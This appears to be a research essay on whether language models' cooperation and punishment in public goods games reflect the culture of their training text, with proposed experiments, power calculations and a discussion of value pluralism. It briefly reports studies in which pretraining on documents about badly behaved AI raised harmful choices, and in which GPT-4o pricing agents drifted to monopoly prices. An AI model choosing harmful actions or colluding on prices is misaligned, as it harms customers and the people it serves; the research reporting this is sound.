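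The researchers traced answers from OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used OLMoTrace to search that data for exact word sequences from the model's answers. They traced 26,382 answers in English and about 7,000 in the other languages, and recorded where each matching document came from.

Only about 3% of the words in the English answers were part of such a match, and the figures for the other languages ranged from about 2% in Hindi to 4% in Russian. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and about 1% was in its final verdict. Correct and incorrect verdicts had the same amount of overlap. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises from many texts instead of copying moral judgements.

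The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. The tool was set to cap the density of matches at 0.05, so it may have been unable to find much more than it did. A model could also learn a norm from thousands of documents that express it in different words, and none of them would produce a match.

For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. Post-training involves far less text than pretraining, so its share of the matches doesn't measure its share of the influence.

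The matching documents were mostly in the same language as the answer. Many also came from the corresponding part of the world, although the origin of many Arabic and Spanish documents was unclear. But of the ten web pages that most often matched Arabic answers, most were in English, and the same was true for Hindi.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that any of these documents caused a judgement. A phrase such as "this would cause unnecessary harm" can match a counselling website that had no effect on the judgement. To show a causal effect, researchers would have to remove or replace the text and retrain the model. OLMo 2 is also a poor choice for comparing cultures, because its training text is mainly English.

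### Models built for one country

Using models made for a particular country may not get around the problem of overlapping corpora. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones. One test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differs. The Indian models were no closer to Indian views than the global ones were, and an average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models.

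Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian culture, especially for pretraining. They may be right, but they tested only post-trained models, so the cause could also lie in later training. Some of the Indian models were also global models that their developers trained further on Indian-language text. These models were never pretrained on an Indian corpus, and in some cases the extra training made their answers less Indian.

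*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), a broader comparison covering ten models and six countries, similarly reports that some models knew less about their home country than foreign models did. Building a model in a country, or even training it further on that country's language, is not enough to give it the country's values. It is unknown whether pretraining a model from scratch on local text would be enough.

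### Hidden differences or overlapping corpora

Two explanations fit most of these results. Corpora from different societies may give base models different tendencies to cooperate and punish, which post-training then hides. Or the corpora may overlap so much that the base models differed little even before post-training.

If post-training hides the differences, Chinese and American base models should differ in how they play, in roughly the same direction as people in the two countries, and the gap should shrink after post-training. A single base model should also vary more between prompt languages than its post-trained version does. One version of this explanation is Powdthavee's proposal that models give a standard answer to moral stories that openly describe corruption.

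If Chinese and American training corpora overlap heavily, a Chinese and an American base model should play about as similarly as two American ones. Cultural differences between finished models would then have to come mainly from post-training.

There is good evidence that post-training changes a model's values, but this doesn't show that it hides cultural differences. Nobody appears to have compared base models from different countries in the punishment game. Post-training also doesn't make all models behave alike, since cooperation rates varied widely in Affonso's games. If it hides the influence of the corpus, it probably does so by adding larger, unrelated differences. The big changes between generations of OpenAI's and Google's models are consistent with this.

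Liu and colleagues found some evidence that earlier training can have lasting effects that a model's final opinions don't show. They took Llama models that had all ended up favouring Democrats' answers and instructed them to give Republicans' answers instead. Models that had started out neutral changed 39% of the relevant answers, those that had favoured Democrats from the start changed 14%, and those that had first favoured Republicans changed 2%. However, the earlier training in this study was itself post-training, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

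Overlap in training data is the simpler explanation for the similarity between Chinese and American models, because it doesn't require differences that nobody has observed. Chinese developers' heavy use of Common Crawl supports this explanation. But they may also use a lot of Chinese text that American developers don't, and there is no way to tell how much without a published breakdown of their training data.

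Overlap between corpora does less to explain why a single model gives similar moral ratings in Danish and Bengali, because the text in those languages is largely different even within one corpus. Post-training could be hiding the differences, or the model could be applying to every language what it learned from English, by far the largest part of many corpora.

Base models offer the best evidence on this question, but they don't perfectly reflect a society's writing. Some developers end pretraining with a smaller, more specialised set of text, a stage that *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) calls mid-training. Farid and colleagues note that this text can resemble the explanations an assistant gives. Two base models could therefore already share some of an assistant's habits.

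If base models turned out to play alike, the reason would also be unclear. Their corpora might overlap, or writing might be a poor record of how people treat strangers when money is at stake. If writing is a poor record, even models trained on separate corpora could punish in much the same way.

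## A test that could answer the question

Two experiments could help show whether the origin of training text affects how models cooperate and punish. The first compares existing base and post-trained models, which is cheap but can't isolate the effect of the training text. The second isolates that effect by training new models on text from different places, but it could cost more than a million dollars and needs text that may not exist in large enough amounts.

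### Comparing existing models

Researchers would have models play the 2008 game while varying the developer's country, the prompt language and whether the model has had post-training. With American and Chinese developers and English and Chinese prompts, there are eight combinations.

A developer qualifies only if it pretrained its own model and released both the base and the post-trained version. This rules out the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public base version. It also rules out models built on another developer's base model, such as DeepSeek's version of Llama.

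Each base model and its post-trained counterpart would complete the same unfinished sentence, unlike in Teo's comparison. The post-trained models would then play again with ordinary instructions, because that is how people use them.

In each group, four copies of a model would play ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each combination would have 24 groups, as in Teo's experiment. The prompt would include what everyone gave and earned in earlier rounds. It would also include how much punishment the player received, to make retaliation possible.

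The results could show whether American and Chinese base models play differently, and whether post-training narrows the gap. But any difference might not be due to the origin of the text, because developers also differ in how they filter their text, how much code they include and what they add late in pretraining.

Comparing the United States and China is also a rather weak test of antisocial punishment. Students in Chengdu did relatively little of it, so models that perfectly imitated students in Boston and Chengdu would differ only modestly. Oman or Greece would provide a stronger contrast, but few developers there pretrain large models.

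The computing would cost very little. Each group needs 120 replies, made up of 80 contributions and 40 punishment decisions. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and 20 per answer, running 24 groups with each of four wordings in each of two languages would use about 23 million tokens per model. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at $0.45 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, which comes to about $12 per model. At that price, 64 models would cost less than $1,000. The actual bill would probably be several times higher, because researchers would have to rent hardware to run most base models and reasoning models write much longer answers.

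### Training matched models

The other experiment changes the corpus and keeps everything else the same. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) did this on a small scale, though not to study culture. It trained the same kinds of model on equal numbers of words from the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica and from a mixture that included dialogue, speech to children and simple encyclopedia articles. Models trained on the mixture were better at judging grammar, while those trained on the Britannica were usually better at tracking the state of objects, such as what each box contains after several moves.

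A player in the punishment game also has to keep track of who did what. If the Greek corpus had more long articles than the American one, the two models could punish differently because one follows the game better. The corpora therefore need the same mix of news, forums, fiction and official documents, from the same years and with the same filtering.

The corpora are also hard to match in size. In Vaira and colleagues' experiment, the mixture had 1.37 times as many tokens as the Britannica for the same number of words, so they ran an extra comparison with equal amounts of training. Corpora in different languages would have the same problem.

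The closest precedent for comparing places is *MAPLE*, in which Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained some models from scratch on English-language news from a single continent, using 41.9 billion tokens for each model. These models predicted news from their own continent better than models trained on news from other continents did, so the origin of the text made a measurable difference even within one language and one kind of writing. But the largest single-continent models had only about 1 billion weights and are probably too weak for the game, since even the 1.5B Qwen model hardly responded to other players' contributions.

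*Alignment Pretraining* used models of a more suitable size, with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers varied only the text about AI. One version added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In test scenarios with a choice between two actions, the added documents reduced how often the base model chose the harmful one from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% without the added documents and 9% with them.

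Training on documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training, this model chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. Post-training can evidently preserve or reverse a difference from pretraining, so researchers would need to test each model before and after post-training.

For the cultural experiment, researchers would first build one matched corpus per country and remove any text about public goods games. They would then train the same kind of model on each corpus at least twice, with different random starting values, and have the base models play a public goods game. Finally, they would give every model the same post-training and have it play again.

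The test should include one more model to check that the game can detect an effect of training data. Stories in which people punish their most generous neighbours would make up about 1% of this model's corpus. If it did not punish generous players more than the other models did, the game would be too insensitive, and finding no difference between countries would be weak evidence that the cultural origins of training data don't matter.

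### Choosing the languages

If every model were trained on English text, researchers could use one prompt for all of them. But the English-speaking cities in the 2008 study all had very little antisocial punishment, so even models that learned perfectly from each place would punish in much the same way. Researchers would need new human experiments in countries such as India or Nigeria, where many people write in English.

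Using a different language for each country would allow a comparison between Boston and Muscat, but the corpus and the prompt language would then change together. This would be hard to avoid by comparing cities that share a language, such as Riyadh and Muscat, because such cities tended to punish similarly in the 2008 data. Researchers could machine-translate all the corpora into English, though the translation model might introduce patterns of its own.

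*HPLT 3.0* (2025) already provides single-language models for nearly 60 languages. These are mainly encoders, which researchers use more for analysing text than for producing it, so they may not be able to follow the rules.

### What the training would cost

Each training run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training models. In mid-October, renting one cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, a run would cost about $55,000 to $71,000. Two runs for each of the fifteen countries in the 2008 study would cost $1.6 million to $2.1 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. Prices change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price in one-year contracts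 rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls experiments like this computationally prohibitive at the scale needed for meaningful statistics. That is fair for most universities, but $2 million is a small amount for a leading developer.

Getting enough text may be a bigger obstacle than money. Mukherjee and colleagues paid $395 for their news archive, but they had to compare continents rather than countries because the amount of text per country varied too much. If each country supplied only 42 billion tokens, a model with 6.9 billion weights would cost roughly $4,000 to train, but it would learn much less and might not understand the game.

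Continuing to train an existing base model would cost less. *Alignment Pretraining* found that changing only the last 10% of a base model's training produced most of the improvement in behaviour. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Greek text and another on the same amount of American text. They could also train a third copy on an equal number of tokens of neutral text, as *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) did, to separate the effect of the content from that of extra training. However, every copy would already have learned from the original corpus. The Indian models that became less Indian after extra training are another reason for caution.

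Training matched models from scratch could establish that the choice of corpus changes how they play. It would not show which part of the corpus is responsible, or whether the effect would persist in a commercial model trained on text from around the world.

### Why more games do not help

When researchers compare countries in either experiment, each developer counts as one observation, however many games its models play, because those models share a corpus and a training method. The easiest mistake is to treat each game as independent evidence about a country.

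Suppose researchers measure how often models contribute, and developers within the same country typically differ by 20 percentage points (a standard deviation of 20). With four developers per country, the standard error of the difference between the two countries is

√(20²/4 + 20²/4) ≈ 14 points

A gap of 14 points could therefore easily arise by chance. The next table shows what happens as each developer's models play more games, assuming they contribute about half the time overall.

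| Games per developer | Correct standard error | Standard error if every game counts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 14.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 14.2 points | 1.1 points |

Playing more games makes each developer's average more precise, but it provides no information about developers outside the sample. With 100 games per developer and no real difference between the countries, a researcher who counted every game as independent would find a "significant" difference about 63% of the time.

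Even the correct analysis would have little chance of detecting a real difference with so few developers. A standard test on four developers per country requires an observed gap of about 35 points for significance at the 5% level. If the true gap is 20 points, the test has only about a one-in-five chance of finding it. For an 80% chance, the approximate number of developers per country is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/20)² ≈ 16

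Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The last fraction is the spread between developers divided by the gap that researchers want to detect. If the spread were 10 points instead of 20, four or five developers per country would be enough. The 20-point spread is only an illustration, so researchers would have to estimate it for each measure.

Finding sixteen suitable developers in each country would be hard. Even Affonso's 25 models came from only seven developers. Testing more models from the same developers would measure those developers more precisely but wouldn't increase their number.

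Standard statistical corrections can also fail with small samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors when test questions come in related groups. The same method works for games from the same developer, but it needs many groups. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. They cite a usual minimum of about 50 groups. With fewer developers, it is safer to average each developer's results and compare the averages.

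Comparisons within a developer need a smaller sample. To study post-training, researchers can subtract each base model's result from its post-trained version's result, which removes whatever the two have in common. If these changes have a standard deviation of 10 points across developers, a sample of eight developers gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the average change. The same approach works for comparing prompt languages.

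In the training experiment, each corpus counts as one independent observation, no matter how many models are trained on it. Training several models on each corpus is still necessary because the random starting values can change the result. When Vaira and colleagues repeated their training, one type of model went from tracking objects 13.7 points better with the Britannica to tracking them 7.4 points better with the mixture. But training ten models on one Greek corpus and ten on one American corpus would show only that these two corpora differ.

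Researchers could collect several separate corpora from each country or use one corpus from each of many countries. With the fifteen countries studied in 2008, they could test whether models trained on text from places with more antisocial punishment also do more of it. The correlation would have to reach about 0.51 to be significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.67 for an 80% chance of detecting it, so even this experiment could miss a moderate effect.

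### What to measure

Four measures would cover the main differences found in people:

- **First-round contribution.** This is what a model gives before it has seen anyone else's behaviour.
- **Conditional cooperation.** Researchers state what the other three players will give, from 0 to 20 tokens, and record the model's own contribution each time. Teo did this in steps of two tokens, with twenty answers per step.
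- **Antisocial share of punishment.** This is the share of punishment points that go to players who gave at least as much as the punisher.
- **Effect of punishment on contributions.** This is the average contribution with punishment minus the average without it.

Suppose a player who gave 10 tokens assigns 2 points to someone who gave 4, 1 point to someone who gave 10 and 3 points to someone who gave 18. The points assigned to the last two players count as antisocial, so the antisocial share is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Researchers should also report the total number of points, because a share based on very few points is unreliable. They should report the targeting slope too, which doesn't depend on what the punisher gave.

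The antisocial share can be misleading when copies of one model play each other. If all four copies give 10 tokens, any punishment is antisocial by the 2008 definition. Researchers should therefore also present every model with the same fixed set of situations, including some with a clear free rider and some with an unusually generous player.

### Checks on the results

Before the game, researchers should test whether each model understands the rules by having it calculate each player's earnings from a list of contributions. A base model can answer by completing a sentence. Researchers should report results both for all models and for only those that pass, because excluding models that fail might remove more from one country than from the other.

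The test should also vary the wording. Researchers can rename the punishment points, change the order of the players and state what each player kept instead of what they gave. They can also disguise the game, for instance as four neighbours paying for repairs to a shared well. Adding an irrelevant number to the prompt, such as "session 18", should not change the model's answers. If it does, the model may be taking its answers from numbers in the prompt.

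Testing more wordings is a better use of money than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite Žatuchin's estimate that raising the number of repeats from 1 to 20 improved a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365. In their own survey of twenty models, changing the topic, role, language or randomness could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A cultural difference between models should also persist across such changes.

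A model may also repeat typical human answers from published experiments with this game instead of applying the rules. Researchers can detect this by changing the payoffs so that the best choice changes. For example, if each token in the pot returned 1.2 tokens to every player instead of 0.4, even a selfish player should contribute everything. A model that still contributed about half would probably be repeating a familiar answer. Smaller changes, such as using five players with 35 tokens each, would show whether the model's behaviour depends on the familiar numbers.

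Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, reduced the risk of recall in another way, by comparing models with human data that became public only after the models' training data ended. These data included the public goods games run by Alsobay and colleagues. In the training experiment, researchers can remove the relevant documents instead. *Alignment Pretraining* did something similar on a much larger scale, replacing the 9.3% of pretraining text that its filter flagged as about AI.

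A second translator who hasn't seen the original should translate each translated prompt back into the first language. This would probably have caught the mistake in Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts. A native speaker should also check that the words for "punish" and "contribute" have similar connotations in each language.

Finally, researchers should report unreadable replies separately for each model, language and type of target, and never count them as zeros or defections. They can then calculate the results twice, once as if every unreadable punishment decision had been 0 points and once as if it had been 10. If the difference between countries disappears in either version, the evidence is too weak to establish that difference.

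### Comparing models with the 2008 students

Because the data from Herrmann and colleagues are public, researchers can calculate every measure based on the students' choices in exactly the same way for people and models. Similarly, in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) gave models the same experiments as people and applied the same statistical tests.

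The comparison should cover the full range of choices as well as the averages. Teo compared the distribution of the models' contributions with that of the students in St. Gallen, round by round, and found that the models' choices would have had to move by about 4.5 to 6.5 tokens on average to match. The students' contributions also fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly at every model size. Comparing each model with the students in all sixteen cities would show whether it is any closer to those from the country its text came from.

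One city will always be the closest, even if the match is poor. Researchers therefore need to know how much two groups of students from the same city typically differ. They can estimate this by repeatedly sampling whole groups from the human data. Na and colleagues used a similar method to build a score on which 100 means as close as another human sample and 0 means no better than an uninformed guess. In their public goods games, a model given no description of the players scored −1.0.

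Agents running on the same model may all make the same choice. In Cross and colleagues' experiment, every GPT-4o agent punished a selfish player until the researchers gave the agents different personas. Personas can therefore add variation, but every model would need the same set, and the personas should not mention nationalities or places.

Researchers could also give models the same decisions the students faced. They would show a model the contributions in a real group and the punishment one student had received, ask it to assign points, and compare its answer with the student's. The 1,120 students faced up to 33,600 such decisions over ten rounds. Every model would then have the same opportunities to punish generous players and free riders, even if it had made its own groups unusually cooperative. However, the model would be responding to a history of choices it hadn't made.

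### What each explanation predicts

The two experiments are most informative together. If existing American and Chinese base models play alike but matched models trained on separate corpora play differently, the existing models are probably alike because the companies' corpora overlap. If the matched models also play alike, but the model trained on stories about punishing generous people plays differently, then ordinary writing probably contains too little about how a society treats cooperators to affect how a model plays.

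The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounts for most of the differences. In practice, several could be true at once.

| Main cause | Existing models | Matched models trained from scratch | Different wordings and repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Base models differ by country in the same direction as people, and post-training may narrow the gap | Models differ before any post-training, in roughly the same order as people | The order of the corpora stays the same |
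| Post-training | Base models play alike, and differences between developers appear only after post-training | Models play alike before post-training and after identical post-training | Changing the example answers changes how a model plays, even with the same corpus |
| Prompt language | Models from most developers shift in the same direction when the language changes | Models trained on English from different countries play alike with the same prompt | The shift remains after back-translation and comprehension checks |
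| Capability | Play depends on model size and comprehension scores, not country | Models differ only if their comprehension scores differ | Differences shrink when the rules are easier to follow |
| Noise | Differences follow neither country nor training stage | The gap between two corpora changes direction when researchers repeat the training | The order of the models changes from one wording to the next |

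## What the findings mean for value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that different sets of values can be reasonable and that none should simply replace the rest. A pluralist developer wouldn't necessarily want a model to punish generous people in places where that is common. The experiments described above could show whether models learn such habits from their training text, but the developer would still have to decide whether to keep those habits.

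If models learned habits of cooperation and punishment from their training text, a developer's choice of corpus would partly determine how a model treats generous people. Adding local text could make a model behave more like local people, but a user in Muscat might then get, without asking for it, an agent that punishes generous partners. If training text had no such effect, local behaviour would have to come from prompts or post-training. That would make the choice more deliberate, though the model's default behaviour could still suit some societies better than others. Survey results so far fit this second possibility better, since Chinese models lean towards American answers and GPT-4o mini condemns cheating the public in almost every language.

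### Three forms of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The first, Overton pluralism, is to present every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can exclude some answers for other reasons, such as safety.

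A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a perspective someone specifies, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a culture. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer about as often as a particular population does. If 30% of people in a country would say yes to a question, the model should say yes about 30% of the time.

In the earlier example, one player gives 20 tokens and the other three give 10 each. Suppose players in this group commonly punish high contributors, and one of the three asks a model how many punishment points to assign.

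With Overton pluralism, the model would describe several options, such as assigning no points or contributing more in the next round. Whether it should also list punishing the high contributor depends on how many people would agree with that, which the 2008 experiment can't tell us because it recorded only what students did. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers can create false balance. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each answer has.

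With steerable pluralism, a user could tell a model to follow local custom, and it would recommend punishing cooperators where that was the custom. Developers would have to decide whether to allow this. A broad instruction such as "act like a student from Muscat" would also encourage stereotyping, since many students there punished only free riders.

With distributional pluralism, the model would recommend punishment as often as local players punish, so two users could ask the same question and get opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model gives common answers more often even if they are harmful, and that it is unclear which population a general assistant should match.

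They also suggest that pretraining on more text from a population is a promising way to make a model's answers match that population's. For punishment, this would work only if people's writing reflects how they punish. Post-training might then undo some of the effect, because Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard methods for it make models match human populations less well.

### Later work and criticism

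A developer who wants a pluralistic model also has to say whose views it should reflect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A model can match a population's average while misrepresenting everyone in it. Suppose half of a city's players would punish a generous person 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two halves' rates would still match the city's average of 50%.

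Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real human population to compare with. Seven of these tested steerable pluralism by country or region and ten tested distributional pluralism that way, but none did so for Overton pluralism. A developer who wants a model to present the views that people in Oman consider reasonable therefore has little to guide them.

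An earlier system for Overton pluralism combined a main model, several community-specific models and another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. However, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes research by Poole-Dayan and others in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

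Steerable pluralism is difficult to verify from a model's answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models that were supposed to follow an organisation's decision policy. In one area, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the policy's reasoning. A model told to follow a local punishment norm could likewise choose the right target for the wrong reason, for instance by assigning more points whenever a larger number appears.

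*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises all three forms for paying too little attention to how people organise and dispute their values. It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that power and position affect which values prevail. In the punishment game, a norm could persist because a few harsh punishers intimidate everyone else. A model that copied the average behaviour would then favour the punishers' values.

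Kazeev and Phan (2026) object more fundamentally in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that developers should aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where these conflict with many people's preferences. Models could still adapt to local conventions and to genuine differences in values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. But they should not help someone pay a bribe, even where bribes are normal.

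This proposal doesn't settle the case of the generous player. Assigning punishment points breaks none of the three limits, because the rules of the game allow it. Advising it could still be incompetent, but Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's goal. Provoking a generous partner is probably a mistake if the user wants to earn as much as possible, but it may not be if the user mainly wants nobody to stand out.

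Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that their defence of these limits comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each limit has a standard other than popularity, such as whether a claim is true or whether officials apply the law predictably. This reply works better for accuracy than for lawfulness. People can agree on how predictably officials apply a law and still disagree about how much predictability matters compared with loyalty to relatives.

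### Arguments against reproducing the norm

Punishing generous players can cancel the gains from cooperation, as it did in several cities in Herrmann and colleagues' 2008 study. It may also make punishing free riders less effective. In cities where this antisocial punishment was more common, low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received (a rank correlation of −0.87). One explanation the study offers is that people have less reason to give more if they expect to be punished for that too. An agent that copied the norm of punishing generous players could therefore weaken other players' efforts to discourage free riding.

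A defender of the norm could reply that a group may care about more than its earnings. It is also unclear how much one agent's restraint would achieve if everyone else kept punishing. These are reasons to ask the group what it wants, but they don't show that it wants its generous members punished.

People may also disapprove of behaviour that is common among them. The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* reports that most published studies find that people dislike punishers. People seem to approve of punishers only in the few situations where a selfish or competitive motive is very unlikely. Bribery is an example from outside the laboratory. Kazeev and Phan report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can agree with that and still want the practice to end.

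But researchers would have to measure local disapproval before relying on it. Much of the laboratory evidence on punishment comes from Western participants, and people elsewhere may approve of punishing someone who seems to be showing off. Kazeev and Phan also cite survey results in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. In such cases, a common practice may have considerable local support.

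### Arguments for caution

Experimenters label punishment "antisocial" based on what the target contributed, whatever the punisher intended. In *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the 2008 data and compared each contribution with the group's median. When players had the opportunity to punish a low contributor, they did so 46% of the time, compared with 18% for high contributors. Within a group, players who punished low contributors more often also tended to punish high contributors more often. The correlation averaged 0.29, and the average was positive in all sixteen cities.

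Players who often punished low contributors had been no more generous than others when punishment was unavailable, so dividing people into altruistic and antisocial punishers is misleading. A developer who wanted a model to copy only the human habit of punishing free riders might find it hard to separate from antisocial punishment, though nobody has shown that the two go together in models.

The label "antisocial" describes the consequences of this punishment more accurately than the motives, since groups with more of it tended to cooperate less. A developer can object to the behaviour for this reason without assuming anything about motives.

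However, cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a simulated market in which two GPT-4o agents repeatedly set prices. When the prompt told them not to undermine profits, prices drifted up to the monopoly level and sometimes beyond it. In such a market, the firm that does most to keep prices high is the high contributor, and punishing it could benefit customers. Whether a developer should want agents to protect high contributors therefore depends on what the contributions support.

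Another possibility is that the norm enforces equality, but equality of earnings is a poor justification for punishing high contributors in the public goods game. They already earn less than anyone who gave less, so reducing inequality would mean punishing the low contributors. Some people do value equality enough to accept a loss for it. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* cites a survey in the United States, the United Kingdom and India in which about 14% to 18% of participants preferred a heavy tax on the wealthiest to a lighter one that would raise more money for the poor.

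The norm might instead enforce modesty or conformity. Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* found that a clear pattern in what most people do encouraged punishment of unusually generous group members but not of unusually stingy ones. This is good evidence that conformity can motivate antisocial punishment.

Other experiments suggest that conformity has a limited influence on punishment. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, observers could pay a fixed price to punish any or all of the players. They punished almost only defectors, even when most players had defected. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, described earlier, also counts against the conformity explanation. But the observers in the first experiment were from the United States, and both experiments differ from the repeated game in which students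 in Muscat punished generous players, so conformity could still explain the punishment in Muscat.

A model that behaves the same way everywhere could spread one society's norms. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's answers showed smaller differences between rich Western countries and the rest of the world than surveys do. If people in many countries rely on the same model for moral advice, their views could converge too, though the study did not measure effects on users.

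The risk of imposing foreign norms is a serious concern in general, but a weaker reason to copy antisocial punishment. Giving more did not lead to more punishment in any of the sixteen cities, so sparing generous players is hardly the custom of one society. The risk seems greater for questions on which reasonable groups differ, such as how much each member should contribute or how harshly to punish a first offence.

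### Advising, acting and simulating

A model that gives advice can describe a norm without following it. To advise a new player in Muscat accurately, it would need to warn them that contributing more may not reduce their punishment. It could then explain the likely cost of each option and leave the decision to the player. This fits Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues consider useful for advice.

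Advice about whom to respect could also affect how much people cooperate. Pires and colleagues simulated populations in which everyone judges others by the same rule and has the option of helping only people with a good reputation. The table shows how often people cooperated under four rules. Under each rule, people approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing to.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Cooperation |
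|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | about 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | about 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | about 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | about 24% |

The two rules that disapprove of helping a bad person produced the most and the least cooperation. A developer therefore can't tell whether a norm is harmful just because it condemns some generous acts. These results assume that everyone adopts the rule and shares one opinion of each person, so they show a possible long-term effect of a model's advice and are not a forecast.

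An agent that acts for someone needs more restrictions than an adviser, because it spends the user's money and can harm other people. The user can agree to pay to punish someone, but can't consent to the loss on the target's behalf. A sensible default would be not to punish generous players, even where doing so is common. If the user explicitly asks the agent to punish them, the developer has to decide whether the other players' agreement to the rules justifies it.

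Agents can also be too generous with their users' money. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 people in Sweden where, in some rounds, another group member chose each player's contribution. Players were much more likely to punish this person for giving a lot on their behalf than for giving little. Even among players who had previously punished only low contributors, 60% punished this person at least once for a high contribution.

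A prompt may not be enough to steer an agent towards its user's values. Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's preferences from its choices in three games. The model's aversion to having more than the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 in people, and its choices hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Telling it to be selfish had only a modest effect, but training it on a few hundred examples changed its preferences substantially.

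A simulation, by contrast, must include antisocial punishment to be accurate. Suppose a city government uses simulated residents to test a scheme in which neighbours can fine each other for not helping to maintain a park. If the simulated residents never fine the most helpful neighbours, the scheme could succeed in the simulation, as punishment did in Boston, and then fail in the real city, as punishment did in Athens. Distributional pluralism is the right aim here, provided that the model reproduces the different types of people and not just their average. The developer should also keep antisocial punishment out of agents that act for real users.

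### Groups of agents with different norms

Agents that follow their own users' local norms could punish each other. Suppose three agents each give all 20 of their tokens and punish anyone who gives less, while a fourth gives 10 of its 20 and punishes anyone who gives more. Their contributions total 70 tokens, and each agent receives 28 from the pot, so the three have 28 tokens each and the fourth has 38. If every agent then assigns 2 punishment points to each of its targets, the three end with 20 tokens each and the fourth with 14. Punishment has destroyed 48 of the group's 122 tokens, and no agent has more than the 20 it would have had if no one had contributed.

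No published experiment appears to have mixed agents whose punishment norms come from different societies, so the closest evidence concerns other differences. When Li and Shirado put reasoning and non-reasoning models in the same group, the reasoning models' free riding led the non-reasoning models to contribute less. In Pires and colleagues' simulations, rules close to image score, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, produced only moderate cooperation but were much more robust than stern judging when people disagreed about who was good. A simple rule that most agents can apply consistently may therefore be safer in a mixed group than one that works best when everyone shares it.

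Agents could also agree on a rule before they start. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* proposes structured negotiation between perspectives, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the public goods game, the agents could settle how much each should give and when punishment is justified. The models in *CoopEval* cooperated much more when they could sign contracts, which is some evidence that such agreements can help. But those contracts concerned payments, and agents with different norms might not agree on a rule.

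### What developers say about cultural difference

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to AI that respects local laws and reflects cultural norms and values. But under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, local adaptation in products such as ChatGPT must never override any principle ranked above a "guideline", except to comply with the law.

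These rules allow much local variation but don't settle how an agent should treat a generous player. If no higher principle forbids punishing such a player, "reflecting cultural norms" could include doing so. OpenAI would also have to decide whether a cultural norm means what people usually do or what they think is right.

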